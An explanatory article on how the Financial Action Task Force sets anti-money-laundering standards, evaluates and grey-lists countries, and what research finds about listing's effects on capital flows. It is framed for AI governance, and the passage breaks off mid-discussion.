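# How the Financial Action Task Force works, and what its record suggests for AI governance

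## What the FATF is and what its Recommendations require

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets global standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. Officials call this field AML/CFT, short for anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism. The leaders of the G7 created the FATF in 1989. It is not based on a treaty and cannot fine anyone, yet more than 200 countries and territories have committed to apply its standards, which is why some writers on AI governance have taken it as a model.

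### Money laundering and the lax country

Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look like lawful income. A drug dealer with €300,000 in banknotes cannot easily buy a flat with them, because somebody will ask where they came from. If he owns a car wash, he can each week record €3,000 in sales for washes that never happened, pay the cash into the bank as takings, and pay tax on it. After two years, his bank balance looks like the profit of a small business.

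That scheme needs only one country. With a second, the dealer can pick the one with weaker rules. Suppose country A makes its banks identify every customer, while country B lets anyone open an account in a company's name without saying who owns the company. The dealer gets his money into B and sends it back to A as payment on an invoice. The bank in A sees an ordinary transfer from a licensed foreign bank. A's rules are as strict as before, but they now protect A much less. B earns fees and attracts deposits by being lax, so it has little reason to change unless others press it to.

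The pattern also appears in newer markets such as cryptocurrency. When the FATF (2026) announced its latest count of national rules on cryptocurrency, it warned that organised crime groups were using gaps in implementation to move billions in criminal proceeds.

### From drug money to weapons programmes

According to the FATF's account of its first report, the G7 leaders and the President of the European Commission set up the task force at their Paris summit in July 1989, as part of a package against drug trafficking. They invited eight more countries to join, which made sixteen founding members. The group published forty Recommendations in 1990, less than a year after its creation.

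The FATF later revised the Recommendations in 1996, 2003 and 2012, according to the German financial supervisor BaFin. The 1996 revision extended them beyond drug money to the proceeds of other crimes. In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, governments extended the FATF's mandate to terrorist financing, and it issued eight "Special Recommendations", later adding a ninth. Terrorist financing poses a different problem from money laundering, which hides where money came from. The money may be honestly earned wages, so what matters is where it is going.

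*The FATF Recommendations* (FATF, 2012) merged the terrorism rules into a single list of forty recommendations and added proliferation financing, meaning the funding of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programmes. Under Recommendation 7, countries should freeze the assets of people and companies named by the UN Security Council. In October 2020 the FATF also asked countries and banks to assess the risk that someone would evade those sanctions.

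### A body without a treaty

The FATF operates under its *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019), which ministers of the member governments approved in Washington that April. Members commit to "endorse and fully implement" the Recommendations and to undergo mutual evaluation, a review by experts mostly from other countries, whose report the FATF publishes. The mandate "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". Lawyers call this kind of arrangement soft law, meaning that states make a political commitment that no court can enforce.

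The Recommendations bind a bank once a national legislature or regulator has turned them into domestic rules, which carry domestic penalties.

The FATF makes its decisions in the plenary, the meeting of all members, which adopts standards, admits members, and approves the budget and reports. The plenary meets at least three times a year, normally in February, June and October. It decides by consensus, which in diplomatic practice means that no member maintains an objection. A majority therefore cannot outvote any member, whether it is as large as the United States or China or as small as Iceland.

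The FATF's president is drawn from its members and serves a single two-year term. Giles Thomson of the United Kingdom took over in July 2026. The OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich economies, provides and houses the secretariat, but the FATF is a separate body with its own budget. Each member pays an equal base fee plus an amount based on the OECD's scale of contributions. Officials and technical experts from member governments share the work with the secretariat, which helps explain how a small permanent staff can serve a worldwide system.

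Until 2019, the FATF had fixed-term mandates that ministers had to renew. Its current mandate has no end date, and ministers have committed to meeting every two years from 2022 to set its direction.

### Members, and everyone else

The FATF's 40 members are 38 countries and territories, the European Commission and the Gulf Co-operation Council. Members include China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United States, whose system the FATF (2026) recently evaluated. Most of the world's large financial centres are in member jurisdictions.

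Russia is still a member, but the plenary suspended it on 24 February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began. According to Orrick's *FATF suspends Russia’s task force membership* (2023), this was the first suspension in the FATF's history, and Russia must still apply the standards and pay its share of the budget. The stated reason was that Russia's conduct was contrary to the FATF's core principles on security and the integrity of the financial system, not that it had failed an evaluation. The suspension was still in force when the FATF (2026) reported the outcomes of its June plenary.

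The FATF's forty members are too few to close the gap that country B opens, so nine regional bodies extend the standards to the rest of the world. They cover Asia and the Pacific, the Caribbean, Latin America, Eurasia, the Middle East and North Africa, three parts of sub-Saharan Africa and, through a committee of the Council of Europe, European countries outside the FATF. Each regional body endorses the Recommendations, evaluates its own members by the same method and publishes the results. *Global Network*, a page by the Caribbean body (CFATF), adds that the regional bodies also help their members put the standards into practice. Some countries belong both to the FATF and to a regional body. The whole network covers 205 jurisdictions, a word the FATF prefers to "countries" because places such as Hong Kong have their own financial law.

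So more than 160 jurisdictions are subject to standards adopted by a plenary of 40 members. The regional bodies are associate members. They may attend closed sessions and take part in drafting, but under the mandate only full members make the plenary's decisions. In February 2026 the FATF agreed measures to give the regional bodies more voice (FATF, 2026), and in June it launched a Global Strategy Group in which their chairs meet the FATF president. Jamaica and Nigeria have also been attending plenaries as guests in their own right. The new group is consultative, though, and decisions are still reserved for full members.

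### Three Recommendations up close

The forty Recommendations cover national policy and co-ordination (1 and 2), money laundering offences and the confiscation of proceeds (3 and 4), the financing of terrorism and proliferation (5 to 8), the duties of banks and other firms (9 to 23), the ownership of companies and trusts (24 and 25), the powers of authorities (26 to 35), and international co-operation (36 to 40). Most are a few paragraphs long, with interpretive notes that add detail and a glossary that defines terms. Countries must follow all three, but they can adapt the measures to their own legal systems.

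Recommendation 10, on customer due diligence, requires countries to forbid anonymous accounts and accounts in obviously fictitious names. A bank must carry out checks when it takes on a customer, when a one-off transaction exceeds 15,000 dollars or euros, when it suspects laundering or terrorist financing, and when it doubts identity information it holds. It identifies the customer and verifies the identity against reliable independent documents. If the customer is a company, the bank also finds the beneficial owner, the real person who owns or controls it. The bank asks what the account is for, then monitors whether the transactions fit that purpose. The dealer's car wash, for example, may pass the initial checks but fail in its second year, when its takings imply more cars than the site could handle. A bank that cannot complete the checks must refuse the business or end the relationship.

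Recommendation 20 requires countries to make banks report suspicious funds by law. If a bank suspects, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that funds are the proceeds of crime or are linked to terrorism, it must report promptly to the financial intelligence unit, a national office that collects and analyses such reports. The duty covers transactions of any size, including attempted ones. The bank does not have to prove anything or know which crime produced the money. Under Recommendation 21, it may not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects it from liability if it reported in good faith.

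Recommendation 24 deals with companies, including the trick that country B made possible. Countries must make sure that their authorities can quickly get adequate, accurate and up-to-date information on who really owns a company. This has been one of the harder Recommendations to meet, and in the 2019 mandate ministers conceded that few countries had fully shown that such information was available. The plenary tightened the text in March 2022. Companies must now obtain the information themselves, and a public body must hold it, in a register or through an alternative mechanism that works as efficiently.

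Under Recommendation 1, which qualifies all of this, states and firms should put their effort where the risk is higher. The FATF calls this the risk-based approach. A February 2025 revision also requires countries to allow and encourage simpler checks where the risk is low.

### Who does what

The FATF has no direct authority over banks, so its Recommendations reach them through national governments. The FATF's plenary adopts a Recommendation. A state turns it into law, sets up a financial intelligence unit and names a supervisor, often the central bank or a financial regulator. The supervisor issues detailed rules, inspects banks and punishes those that fall short. Banks check their customers and file reports with the financial intelligence unit, which analyses them and passes the useful ones to police and prosecutors. Casinos, estate agents, lawyers, accountants and dealers in precious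 metals have similar duties, at least for some of their business.

Private firms therefore do most of the daily work and bear much of the cost. The FATF judges states and does not inspect firms as a regulator would. A bank that breaks the rules answers to its national supervisor.

The people who help negotiate the FATF's standards often work for the agencies that apply them. The finance ministry leads Germany's delegation, which usually includes staff from BaFin, the agency that applies the standards to German banks.

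### How the standards change: virtual assets

Since the standards are not a treaty, the FATF's plenary can amend them by agreeing a new text and publishing it, without any parliament having to ratify the change. It has done so more than fifteen times since 2012, sometimes to fix a definition and sometimes to follow the UN Security Council. Changes can still take years. The Security Council first adopted a humanitarian exemption from sanctions in December 2022, and the FATF did not add it to Recommendation 6 until June 2026.

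The FATF's response to cryptocurrency shows how it changes its Recommendations. Bitcoin began in 2009, and for years the rules in many countries did not cover the exchanges that traded it. In October 2018 the plenary revised Recommendation 15, on new technologies, and defined two terms. A "virtual asset" is, roughly, a digital representation of value that people can trade or transfer and can use for payment or investment. A "virtual asset service provider" is a business that exchanges, transfers or safeguards such assets for customers. The interpretive note followed in June 2019. It required countries to license or register these businesses, supervise them and hold them to duties much like a bank's, including the "Travel Rule", which requires information identifying the sender and the recipient to accompany a transfer.

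Countries took far longer to change their laws. The FATF (2026) counted evaluators' ratings on the revised Recommendation 15 in its seventh *Targeted Update* on virtual assets. These ratings measure technical compliance, meaning whether the required laws and powers exist.

| Year of count | Jurisdictions assessed | Compliant | Largely compliant | Partially compliant | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
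| 2022 | 53 | 0 | 12 | 33 | 8 |
| 2023 | 98 | 1 | 24 | 50 | 23 |
| 2024 | 130 | 1 | 32 | 65 | 32 |
| 2025 | 138 | 1 | 40 | 68 | 29 |
| 2026 | 149 | 1 | 51 | 64 | 33 |

By April 2026, almost seven years after the interpretive note, 52 of 149 assessed jurisdictions (about 35%) had reached one of the two upper grades, up from 23% in 2022. The trend is hard to measure precisely because the number of assessed jurisdictions nearly tripled over the period, and those added later may differ from the early cases. Another 56 jurisdictions in the network had no published rating on the revised text.

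Governments report more progress than evaluators find. In the 2026 survey, 124 of 145 respondents said they had assessed the risks of virtual assets, yet evaluators found that only 48 of 149 jurisdictions met or mostly met the criterion on assessing those risks and acting on them. Some of the difference arises because ratings can lag behind new laws. Governments probably also judge themselves generously, and the FATF did not verify their replies.

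Of the 109 jurisdictions that answered the question on the Travel Rule, 91 had legislated for it. According to the body of the update, 55 of those 91 had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action focused on it, although the summary puts the share at "almost half". The FATF's figure of 83% for legislation excludes jurisdictions that did not reply and those that ban the business outright. The 91 make up 44% of the full network of 205.

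The standards allow governments to ban virtual asset businesses, and a growing number have done so. In 2023, 16 survey respondents prohibited these businesses wholly or in part, and by 2026 the number was 33. A state that chooses a ban does not have to build a licensing system, but it still has to find and punish firms that ignore the ban. Only six of the 33 had been rated largely compliant.

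## How a country is evaluated, rated and listed

Every country in the FATF's network eventually undergoes a mutual evaluation. The FATF (2022) designed the fifth round of these evaluations as a six-year cycle. The *Procedures*, which the FATF (2024) updated in October 2024 for this round, set out each step. The FATF amended them again in June 2026, so some of the October 2024 figures may no longer apply. To see how an evaluation works, suppose that country B from the laundering example is a FATF member with large banks and has recently passed a law requiring companies to register their real owners.

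### From questionnaire to published report

B and the FATF secretariat agree on a timetable at least 18 months before the plenary that will discuss the report. Seven months before the assessors arrive, B answers a questionnaire on its laws and describes its money laundering risks. About three months later it sends evidence of results, such as statistics and case studies. B bears the burden of proving that its system works.

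The evaluation team usually has five or six experts, mostly from other FATF members, with at least one each from law, finance and law enforcement. Members volunteer candidates and the FATF president confirms the team. The secretariat also asks other governments how well the country being evaluated has co-operated with them. The country sees their replies and can respond.

Before travelling, the assessors review B's laws and decide which areas need the most attention. The visit takes about 13 to 16 working days. They meet ministries, police, supervisors, banks and other private firms. They can meet the banks and other firms without a government official present if they think one would make people less frank. They count only laws that are in force by the end of the visit, so a bill still before B's parliament does not count.

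At least 29 weeks then pass before the plenary. The team writes a first draft with ratings, B replies, and the team revises it. Outside reviewers, normally three, check the second draft for errors and for consistency with earlier reports. B and the assessors then meet to settle their remaining disagreements. Six weeks before the plenary, the secretariat sends the draft to all members and regional bodies. A working group narrows the disputes to about five issues, and the plenary spends three or four hours on the report.

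B can comment at almost every stage, but its objections rarely decide anything:

| Step | Who can object, and with what effect |
|---|---|
| Choice of assessors | The president confirms the team. It needs B's consent only to add experts from a regional body, the IMF or the World Bank. |
| Areas of focus | B and the reviewers comment, and the assessors decide. |
| Draft report | B comments on both drafts and the reviewers on the second. The assessors decide. |
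| Issues for debate | B and any delegation can propose issues. The working group's co-chairs draw up the list. |
| Adoption | Delegations can contest the findings, but the plenary changes the text only by consensus. It can also defer a report that needs major changes. |
| Publication | At least two parties other than B must raise the same serious flaw to trigger a further review. |
| Follow-up report | At least two delegations other than B must raise concerns to force a debate on the experts' analysis. |

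Therefore, neither an ally nor a rival of B can change a rating alone. Assessors may still have some reason to be lenient, since officials from B could one day evaluate their own countries. If nobody raises a serious flaw, the FATF ordinarily publishes the report within six weeks of adoption.

### Separate grades for laws and results

The assessors give B forty grades for technical compliance, one for each Recommendation, and eleven for effectiveness, one for each Immediate Outcome. An Immediate Outcome is a result that the whole system should produce, such as supervision that works or courts that convict launderers. The FATF's assessment Methodology defines the grades as follows:

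| Technical compliance | Shortcomings | Effectiveness | How far the country achieves the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | None | High | To a very large extent; needs minor improvements |
| Largely compliant | Minor | Substantial | To a large extent; needs moderate improvements |
| Partially compliant | Moderate | Moderate | To some extent; needs major improvements |
| Non-compliant | Major | Low | Not at all or negligibly; needs fundamental improvements |

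Recommendation 24 covers company ownership. Its counterpart, Immediate Outcome 5, concerns whether criminals can in practice hide behind companies and trusts. Suppose B's new law makes every company register its owners, sets fines for those that do not, and gives the police access to the register. The assessors find only minor gaps in the law and rate B largely compliant with Recommendation 24. But they rate B low on Immediate Outcome 5 because the law has had little effect. Only 70,000 of B's 200,000 companies have registered their owners, and the registrar has never checked an entry or fined anyone. When the police looked up the dealer's company, they found his cousin listed as the owner.

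The United States held a similar pair of grades for about two years. The FATF's 2016 evaluation, *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing*, found that serious gaps in the law kept authorities from getting accurate ownership information in time. The US then passed a law requiring companies to report their owners and began collecting the reports in January 2024. The FATF's *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering* (2024) raised the country from non-compliant to largely compliant on Recommendation 24. Its grade of low on Immediate Outcome 5 did not change, because the FATF regrades only technical compliance between evaluations. The two grades were eight years apart, so they are weaker evidence of a gap between law and practice than B's would be.

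### The thresholds

After adopting the report, the plenary places B on one of three tracks. Regular follow-up is the default, and B then mostly reports on itself. In enhanced follow-up, experts from other countries analyse its progress. The weakest countries go to the International Co-operation Review Group, the FATF body that prepares the grey and black lists. Meeting any one of the criteria in a column is enough:

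| Grades | Enhanced follow-up | Referral to the review group |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 Recommendations | 5 or more partially compliant, or 1 non-compliant | 15 or more partially or non-compliant |
| Recommendations 3, 5, 6, 10, 11 and 20 | 1 partially compliant | 3 partially or non-compliant |
| The 11 Immediate Outcomes | 6 or more moderate, or 1 low | 9 or more moderate or low, with at least 2 low; or 6 or more low |

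The six Recommendations with their own test cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, terrorism sanctions, customer checks, record-keeping and the reporting of suspicious transactions. Across all forty Recommendations, 15 weak grades now trigger referral, down from 20 in the previous round. The thresholds for effectiveness have not changed.

Countries can also come before the review group for reasons other than these grades. Any delegation can nominate a country based on direct and specific knowledge, for instance that the country has repealed important laws since its evaluation. A country also faces review if it stays outside the network or does not allow its evaluation to be published promptly.

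### From observation to the grey list

After referral, B has an observation period, generally 12 months, to work through its key recommended actions before it can be publicly listed. These are the most important changes the assessors asked for, normally no more than two or three for each weak outcome. A regional subgroup of the review group then judges whether B has addressed each action fully, largely, partly or not at all. If B has fully or largely addressed them all, the plenary ends the review without putting B on the grey list.

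Otherwise the subgroup writes a new action plan with a deadline for each item, and the FATF asks B's government for a high-level political commitment. After the plenary adopts the plan, it publicly adds B to the list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, known as the grey list.

Under the current rules on objections, once the subgroup agrees on a proposal, only a consensus in the plenary can change it. If neither the subgroup nor the bodies above it can agree, the existing position stands, so a country under review stays under review. One friendly government therefore cannot get B out of review. It could still hold up a public statement about B, since every such statement needs consensus in the plenary.

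While on the list, B normally reports at every second plenary, or at every plenary if it misses most of its deadlines. Once B completes the plan, at least five of the experts who followed its case visit, usually for two days. They meet a minister, officials and private firms to confirm that the reforms are in place and that the government means to keep them. If the findings are good, the FATF takes B off the list at the next round of meetings.

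### What the black list asks of other countries

If B refuses to commit to the plan, or has missed most of its deadlines after about a year, the FATF first calls on its members to have their banks apply enhanced due diligence to B, meaning closer checks in proportion to the risk. If B still does not act, the FATF may call for countermeasures. Member countries could, for example, refuse to let B's banks open branches there, or make their own banks close the accounts through which they handle payments for banks in B.

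The black list consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar on 30 October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), which relays a notice from FinCEN, the financial crimes bureau of the US Treasury. The FATF asks for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and specifies four for Iran. It asks only for enhanced due diligence for Myanmar.

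On the same day, the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list. The FATF does not call for countermeasures against grey-listed countries, but FinCEN told American banks to consider the FATF's position on the jurisdictions concerned when reviewing their policies.

### The United States: two lows and no listing

The FATF published its latest evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026, after assessors visited from 9 to 27 March and the plenary adopted the report in October. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), a critical commentary, gives the main grades. The US scored high or substantial on nine of the eleven outcomes and low on the other two, which cover company ownership and the supervision of businesses outside finance. The supervision grade was low because lawyers, accountants, company service providers and estate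 agents remain outside comprehensive AML/CFT duties. On technical compliance, the US was rated compliant or largely compliant with 30 of the 40 Recommendations.

| Test for referral | Threshold | United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations partially or non-compliant | 15 | 10 |
| Outcomes moderate or low, with at least 2 low | 9 | 2, both low |
| Outcomes low | 6 | 2 |

The remaining test counts weak grades on the six core Recommendations. The US must have had fewer than three, since the plenary chose enhanced follow-up rather than referral. A single low outcome was enough for enhanced follow-up, as were the ten weak Recommendations. Before the report came out, Money Laundering Bulletin's *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER* asked whether the country would ever be on the grey list. The US was not close to being listed, as it would have needed seven more weak outcomes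 on the combined effectiveness test.

The Treasury gave its own account on 6 November, more than three weeks before the report was public. According to Pycraft, the headline of its release was that the FATF had recognised the effectiveness of the US system. That is fair but incomplete. The FATF did call the system mature and highly capable, as PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) also reports, but the same summary refers to "material deficiencies in the system", which the FATF traces to longstanding gaps on ownership and on professions such as law and accountancy.

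The ownership gap had widened since 2024. In March 2025, FinCEN exempted American companies from reporting their owners, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent. Only some foreign companies registered to do business in the US still have to report, and only about owners who are not US persons (Morrison Foerster, *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, 2026). The assessors estimated that the rule now covers 11,667 companies a year, compared with the 32 million that the original rule was meant to cover. The US fell back to partially compliant on Recommendation 24 and received the same low rating on Immediate Outcome 5 as in 2016.

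The assessors acknowledged that American investigators can identify owners in complex cases. But they found that the authorities lack timely access to ownership information, so they cannot look for suspect companies systematically. FinCEN has defended its approach on grounds of privacy and information security. It received about 15 million reports from domestic companies before the exemption, and it plans to delete the information it holds on US persons.

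One of the FATF's key recommended actions for the US is to remove the exemption for US persons. FinCEN had made that exemption permanent about two months before the plenary adopted the report, so compliance would mean reversing a recent policy. If the US has not largely addressed all its key recommended actions in about three years, the Procedures provide for a high-level mission to meet ministers, then a formal statement that the country is insufficiently in compliance, and possibly a discussion of its membership. The plenary, which includes the US, would have to agree to the statement by consensus.

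### Monaco, and who gets listed

Monaco, a principality of fewer than 40,000 people, went through the grey-listing process that the US, the world's largest economy, avoided. Monaco is not a FATF member, so MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe committee that acts as a regional body, evaluated it. The FATF put Monaco on the grey list in June 2024 and removed it 28 months later. Monaco had to accept a public action plan and an inspection of the results, while the US has to report back in about three years.

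This does not prove favouritism, because the tests count weak areas and a country normally reaches the review group by having many. But the tests give every Immediate Outcome the same weight, whatever the country's size. A gap in American company law can help criminals in dozens of other countries, yet it counts as one low rating, as it would in Monaco.

The same method helps explain why critics accuse the FATF of listing poor countries and sparing financial centres. In June 2025, 12 of the 24 jurisdictions on the grey list were African. A government short of trained investigators, supervisors and judges will probably do badly on most outcomes at once, even if little foreign money passes through its banks. A rich country with one large gap will usually stay well below the thresholds. In its simplest form, though, the criticism is too sweeping. The FATF has listed financial centres such as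 the United Arab Emirates and some of its own members, including Iceland, Turkey and South Africa, although it has never listed a G7 country.

The FATF (2024) responded in October 2024 by changing which countries the review group deals with first. A country that meets the referral criteria now has priority if it is a FATF member, if the World Bank classes it as high-income and it has more than two banks, or if its financial sector exceeds 10 billion dollars, measured by broad money (roughly cash plus bank deposits). Other countries wait in a pool while their regional body follows their progress, though the review group can take up their cases at any time. The FATF expected the reform to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round.

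Least developed countries, a UN category for the poorest states, get further relief, but the FATF has described it in two ways. According to its announcement, a least developed country would not have priority unless the FATF agreed that it posed a significant risk. The Procedures of the same month reverse the default for those above the 10 billion dollar line, which go into the pool only if the review group reaches consensus that they do *not* pose a significant risk. Because the FATF works by consensus, one doubtful delegation could keep a country out of active review under the first version but in it under the second. Least developed countries that enter active review normally get two years of observation instead of one.

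The reform does more to spare poor countries than to expose rich ones. Membership and income affect a country's priority only after it meets the referral criteria, which the US did not. But the lower threshold of 15 weak Recommendations makes referral somewhat more likely for all countries, including rich ones.

Results from the fifth round are still too few to test the FATF's forecast. Latvia was the first country to be evaluated under the new Methodology, and MONEYVAL published the report in February 2026, according to eucrim's *MONEYVAL sixth round mutual evaluation report on Latvia* (2026). Belgium and Malaysia were also evaluated early. The FATF adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore the same month, and the one on the US in October. None of these is a least developed country. A referred country also normally has a year of observation before it can be listed, so the grey list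 of October 2026 still mostly reflects the previous round.

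## What listing does to capital flows, laws and crime

Grey listing does not prohibit any transactions, so any economic harm to a listed country comes from the decisions of banks and investors elsewhere. Suppose the FATF has grey-listed country B, and a bank in country A makes and receives payments for one of B's banks. Most of B's companies get paid from abroad through this arrangement, which is called correspondent banking.

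### How a public list can cost money

Many banks keep a risk score for each country in their compliance software and update it when the FATF publishes a new list, according to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026). Say a shop in country A owes €4,000 to a furniture maker in country B. Before B was listed, the payment would have gone through automatically. Now the software stops it, and an employee has to check the furniture maker and the invoice. The money arrives late, and the check may cost the shop's bank more than it earns in fees on the payment.

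A's bank may then reconsider the whole relationship. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) cites a British bank that normally spent no more than £2,400 maintaining a correspondent account. Enhanced checks could add £7,000 to £20,000. If B's bank brings in £8,000 of revenue, the account now loses money. It also carries a risk of punishment, since American regulators' fines in this field reached $15 billion in 2014. A's bank may decide to drop all its customers in B rather than judge each one, a practice known as de-risking.

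B's bank must then send its payments through a bank in a third country, which charges a fee. Between 2012 and 2015, a 1% fall in a country's correspondent links was associated with a 1.3% fall in the value of its cross-border payments. Collin and colleagues do not treat this as cause and effect, because banks also leave places where business is already shrinking.

Investors can react without any compliance software. A fund manager choosing among forty emerging economies may use the grey list as a shortcut and skip the countries on it. The political scientist Julia Morse calls this pressure from banks and investors "market enforcement". In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), she argues that it works when the body publishing the list is a credible judge and the countries it monitors compete for capital.

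### Estimates of the fall in inflows

Early studies found little evidence that listing affected capital flows. Kudrle (2009) followed 38 tax havens from 2000 to 2007 and found no systematic change in their share of offshore banking. Balakina and colleagues, using annual data on 126 countries up to 2015, found no consistent effect on net bank flows. But a fall that lasts a few months may not show up in annual figures, and banks had less to fear from regulators in the early 2000s.

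Collin and colleagues used monthly data for 2004 to 2014 from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. After a country was listed, it received 7 to 10% fewer customer payments from abroad, while the number it sent did not change consistently. The data covered the number of payments but not their value. Morse found a larger effect on banks' cross-border liabilities, roughly what they owe to foreigners, which were about 15% lower in listed countries between 2010 and 2015.

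The largest estimate comes from Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper on 81 mostly emerging economies, 28 of which the FATF had listed. In simplified form, they estimate this equation:

*inflow = country's usual level + δ × listed + controls + error*

"Inflow" is the foreign money entering a country in a quarter, as a percentage of its GDP. "Listed" equals 1 in the quarters around a listing and 0 otherwise, so δ is the effect of listing. The controls matter because a listed country may also be suffering from a war or a credit downgrade, which could itself reduce inflows. Kida and Paetzold used a statistical procedure called lasso to select, from 2,842 candidate variables, those that best predicted either listing or capital flows. They estimate that δ is −7.6, which means that listing reduces inflows by 7.6 percentage points of GDP.

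Lagarda and Verastegui applied the same procedure, and a more flexible one, to 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the list. They found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also measured the sudden drop at publication by comparing each country just before and just after.

The two papers use the same unit, a quarter's flow divided by a quarter's GDP, so their percentages are comparable. If B has an annual GDP of $100 billion, or $25 billion a quarter, they translate as follows:

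| Estimate | Fall in inflows, % of quarterly GDP | Fall in B's inflows per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Kida and Paetzold, main result | 7.6 | $1.9 billion |
| Kida and Paetzold, narrowest time window | 4.8 | $1.2 billion |
| Lagarda and Verastegui, main range | 1.3 to 2.6 | $325 to $650 million |
| Lagarda and Verastegui, drop at publication | 1.2 to 1.4 | $300 to $350 million |

Lagarda and Verastegui also put the total annual impact at about 1.1% of GDP, or $1.1 billion for B, including a rise in money leaving the country. Their annual figures are close to their quarterly percentages divided by four, which would fit a fall in inflows lasting a single quarter. If inflows stayed 2.3% of GDP lower for a full year, B would receive $2.3 billion less. B attracts less foreign money but also owes less to foreigners, so none of these sums is a loss of income.

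The IMF estimate is probably too high, because it is large for the effect of a notice that forbids nothing. The main result covers seven quarters, from three before the listing to three after, and taken literally it implies that B would miss out on about $13 billion. According to the IMF paper, only a quarter of emerging economies had a larger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis.

### Why the estimates disagree

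The FATF lists countries because their institutions are weak, and weak institutions deter investors whether or not a country is listed. A study that controls for this badly will attribute to the listing falls in capital flows that would have happened anyway. Timing also makes the effect hard to measure. Kida and Paetzold found that money started to leave a few quarters before the announcement, presumably because local investors knew the listing was coming. A study that looks only at the publication date will miss that part of the effect, while one with a wide window may include the effects of unrelated events. Collin and colleagues, however, found no significant drop in payments before a listing.

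The results also depend on the choice of controls. Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate for bank inflows is not distinguishable from zero when the equation includes only country and quarter effects, but it grows to about 2% of quarterly GDP as they add American interest rates, credit ratings and other variables. This is a little odd, because American interest rates are the same for every country in a given quarter, so the quarter effects should already account for them. Perhaps the sample changes because some of the added variables have missing data.

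Case-Ruchala and Nance (2024) re-ran Morse's analysis and found that the result depended heavily on the sample. Missing data on the control variables had cut her sample from 47 listed countries to ten. Dropping the controls made little difference within that small sample, so they dropped them and restored all 47 countries. The estimated fall in bank liabilities shrank from about 15% to between 2 and 3%, and was no longer statistically significant. They also applied a newer method to data running to 2020 and found no significant effect on bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid.

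This is weaker evidence of no effect than it sounds. For quarterly bank liabilities, the newer method's 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 26%, which easily includes Morse's figure. The simpler regression on 47 countries is precise enough to exclude a 15% fall, but Case-Ruchala and Nance themselves distrust this sort of regression when countries join the list at different times.

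Their seven interviews with people in the industry also cast doubt on the mechanism. Banks screen customers against dozens or hundreds of lists and buy detailed profiles of individual clients, so a list of countries adds little. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of global banks, has a 107-question form for vetting correspondent banks that doesn't mention the FATF's lists. If fear of regulators drove the fall in payments, payments from strictly supervised countries should have fallen most steeply, but Collin and colleagues found no sign of that in the SWIFT data.

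Listing probably reduces inflows to emerging economies, by an amount closer to Lagarda and Verastegui's estimate than to the IMF paper's. The average effect could still be near zero.

### What governments do about it

Governments behave as if listing would hurt them. Afghanistan passed special legislation the day before a FATF plenary to avoid a harsher listing, and the Philippines passed a law less than a month before one, according to Collin and colleagues. An official told the political scientist Jason Sharman that the prospect of blacklisting concentrated policymakers' minds like "a gun to the head". Morse finds that listing significantly increased the number of states that criminalised terrorist financing.

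Fear of markets may not be the only reason states tighten their rules. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs*, contrasts it with the possibility that they do so because laundering damages their own economies. Case-Ruchala and Nance think the fear itself accounts for much of the list's effect. They call the financial harm a "rational myth" that governments believe in and reform to avoid, which makes the list look powerful. If they are right, the threat could weaken once finance ministries notice that little happens to listed countries.

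Nearly all listed countries eventually get off the list. Kida and Paetzold give the dates of every grey listing from 2000 to 2017, counting an earlier FATF list of "non-cooperative" countries. By the end of February 2020, all those listings had ended except the ones for Syria and Yemen, both at war. But many countries came back. Of the 19 on the grey list in February 2021, 11 had been on it before and left, including Albania, Ghana and Panama. This may be partly because the FATF used to assess mainly laws but after 2013 also graded results, so a country that got off the list by passing laws could be listed again for not applying them.

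Countries' compliance ratings improve mostly in the first few years after an evaluation. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) converts the technical compliance grades into scores from 1 for non-compliant to 4 for compliant. The average was 2.5, halfway between partially and largely compliant, and individual scores ranged from 1.2 to 3.95. Richer countries scored higher. Scores rose by 0.34 to 0.44 points in the about three years between an evaluation and its follow-up report, but by only 0.07 in the roughly seven years before the next evaluation. These figures may somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because the next round applied revised standards and low scores in it could reflect a harder test.

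Those gains are in laws and powers. There is no matching series for effectiveness, which the FATF does not regrade between evaluations.

Critics think this encourages reform on paper. Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Lagarda and Verastegui, argue that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance at real economic cost. The return of 11 countries to the list is consistent with that argument, but the FATF's tougher test could also explain it. Federici argues in *Reassessing Structural, Contextual Constraints in FATF Evaluations* that reports on Argentina, Brazil and Mexico treat governance problems as background, although these are a cause of poor results. An action plan can lead B's parliament to pass a better confiscation law within a year, but it is much less likely to give B honest judges in that time.

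### Is there less laundering?

Studies of capital flows cannot show whether listing affects crime, and Lagarda and Verastegui say that theirs does not. The closest test is by Fracassi and colleagues, who studied evaluations rather than listings. They matched each evaluated country with five similar countries that were not under evaluation, and compared them from two years before the report to four years after. The FATF sets the order of evaluations years ahead, so when a country is evaluated has little to do with its crime rate at the time.

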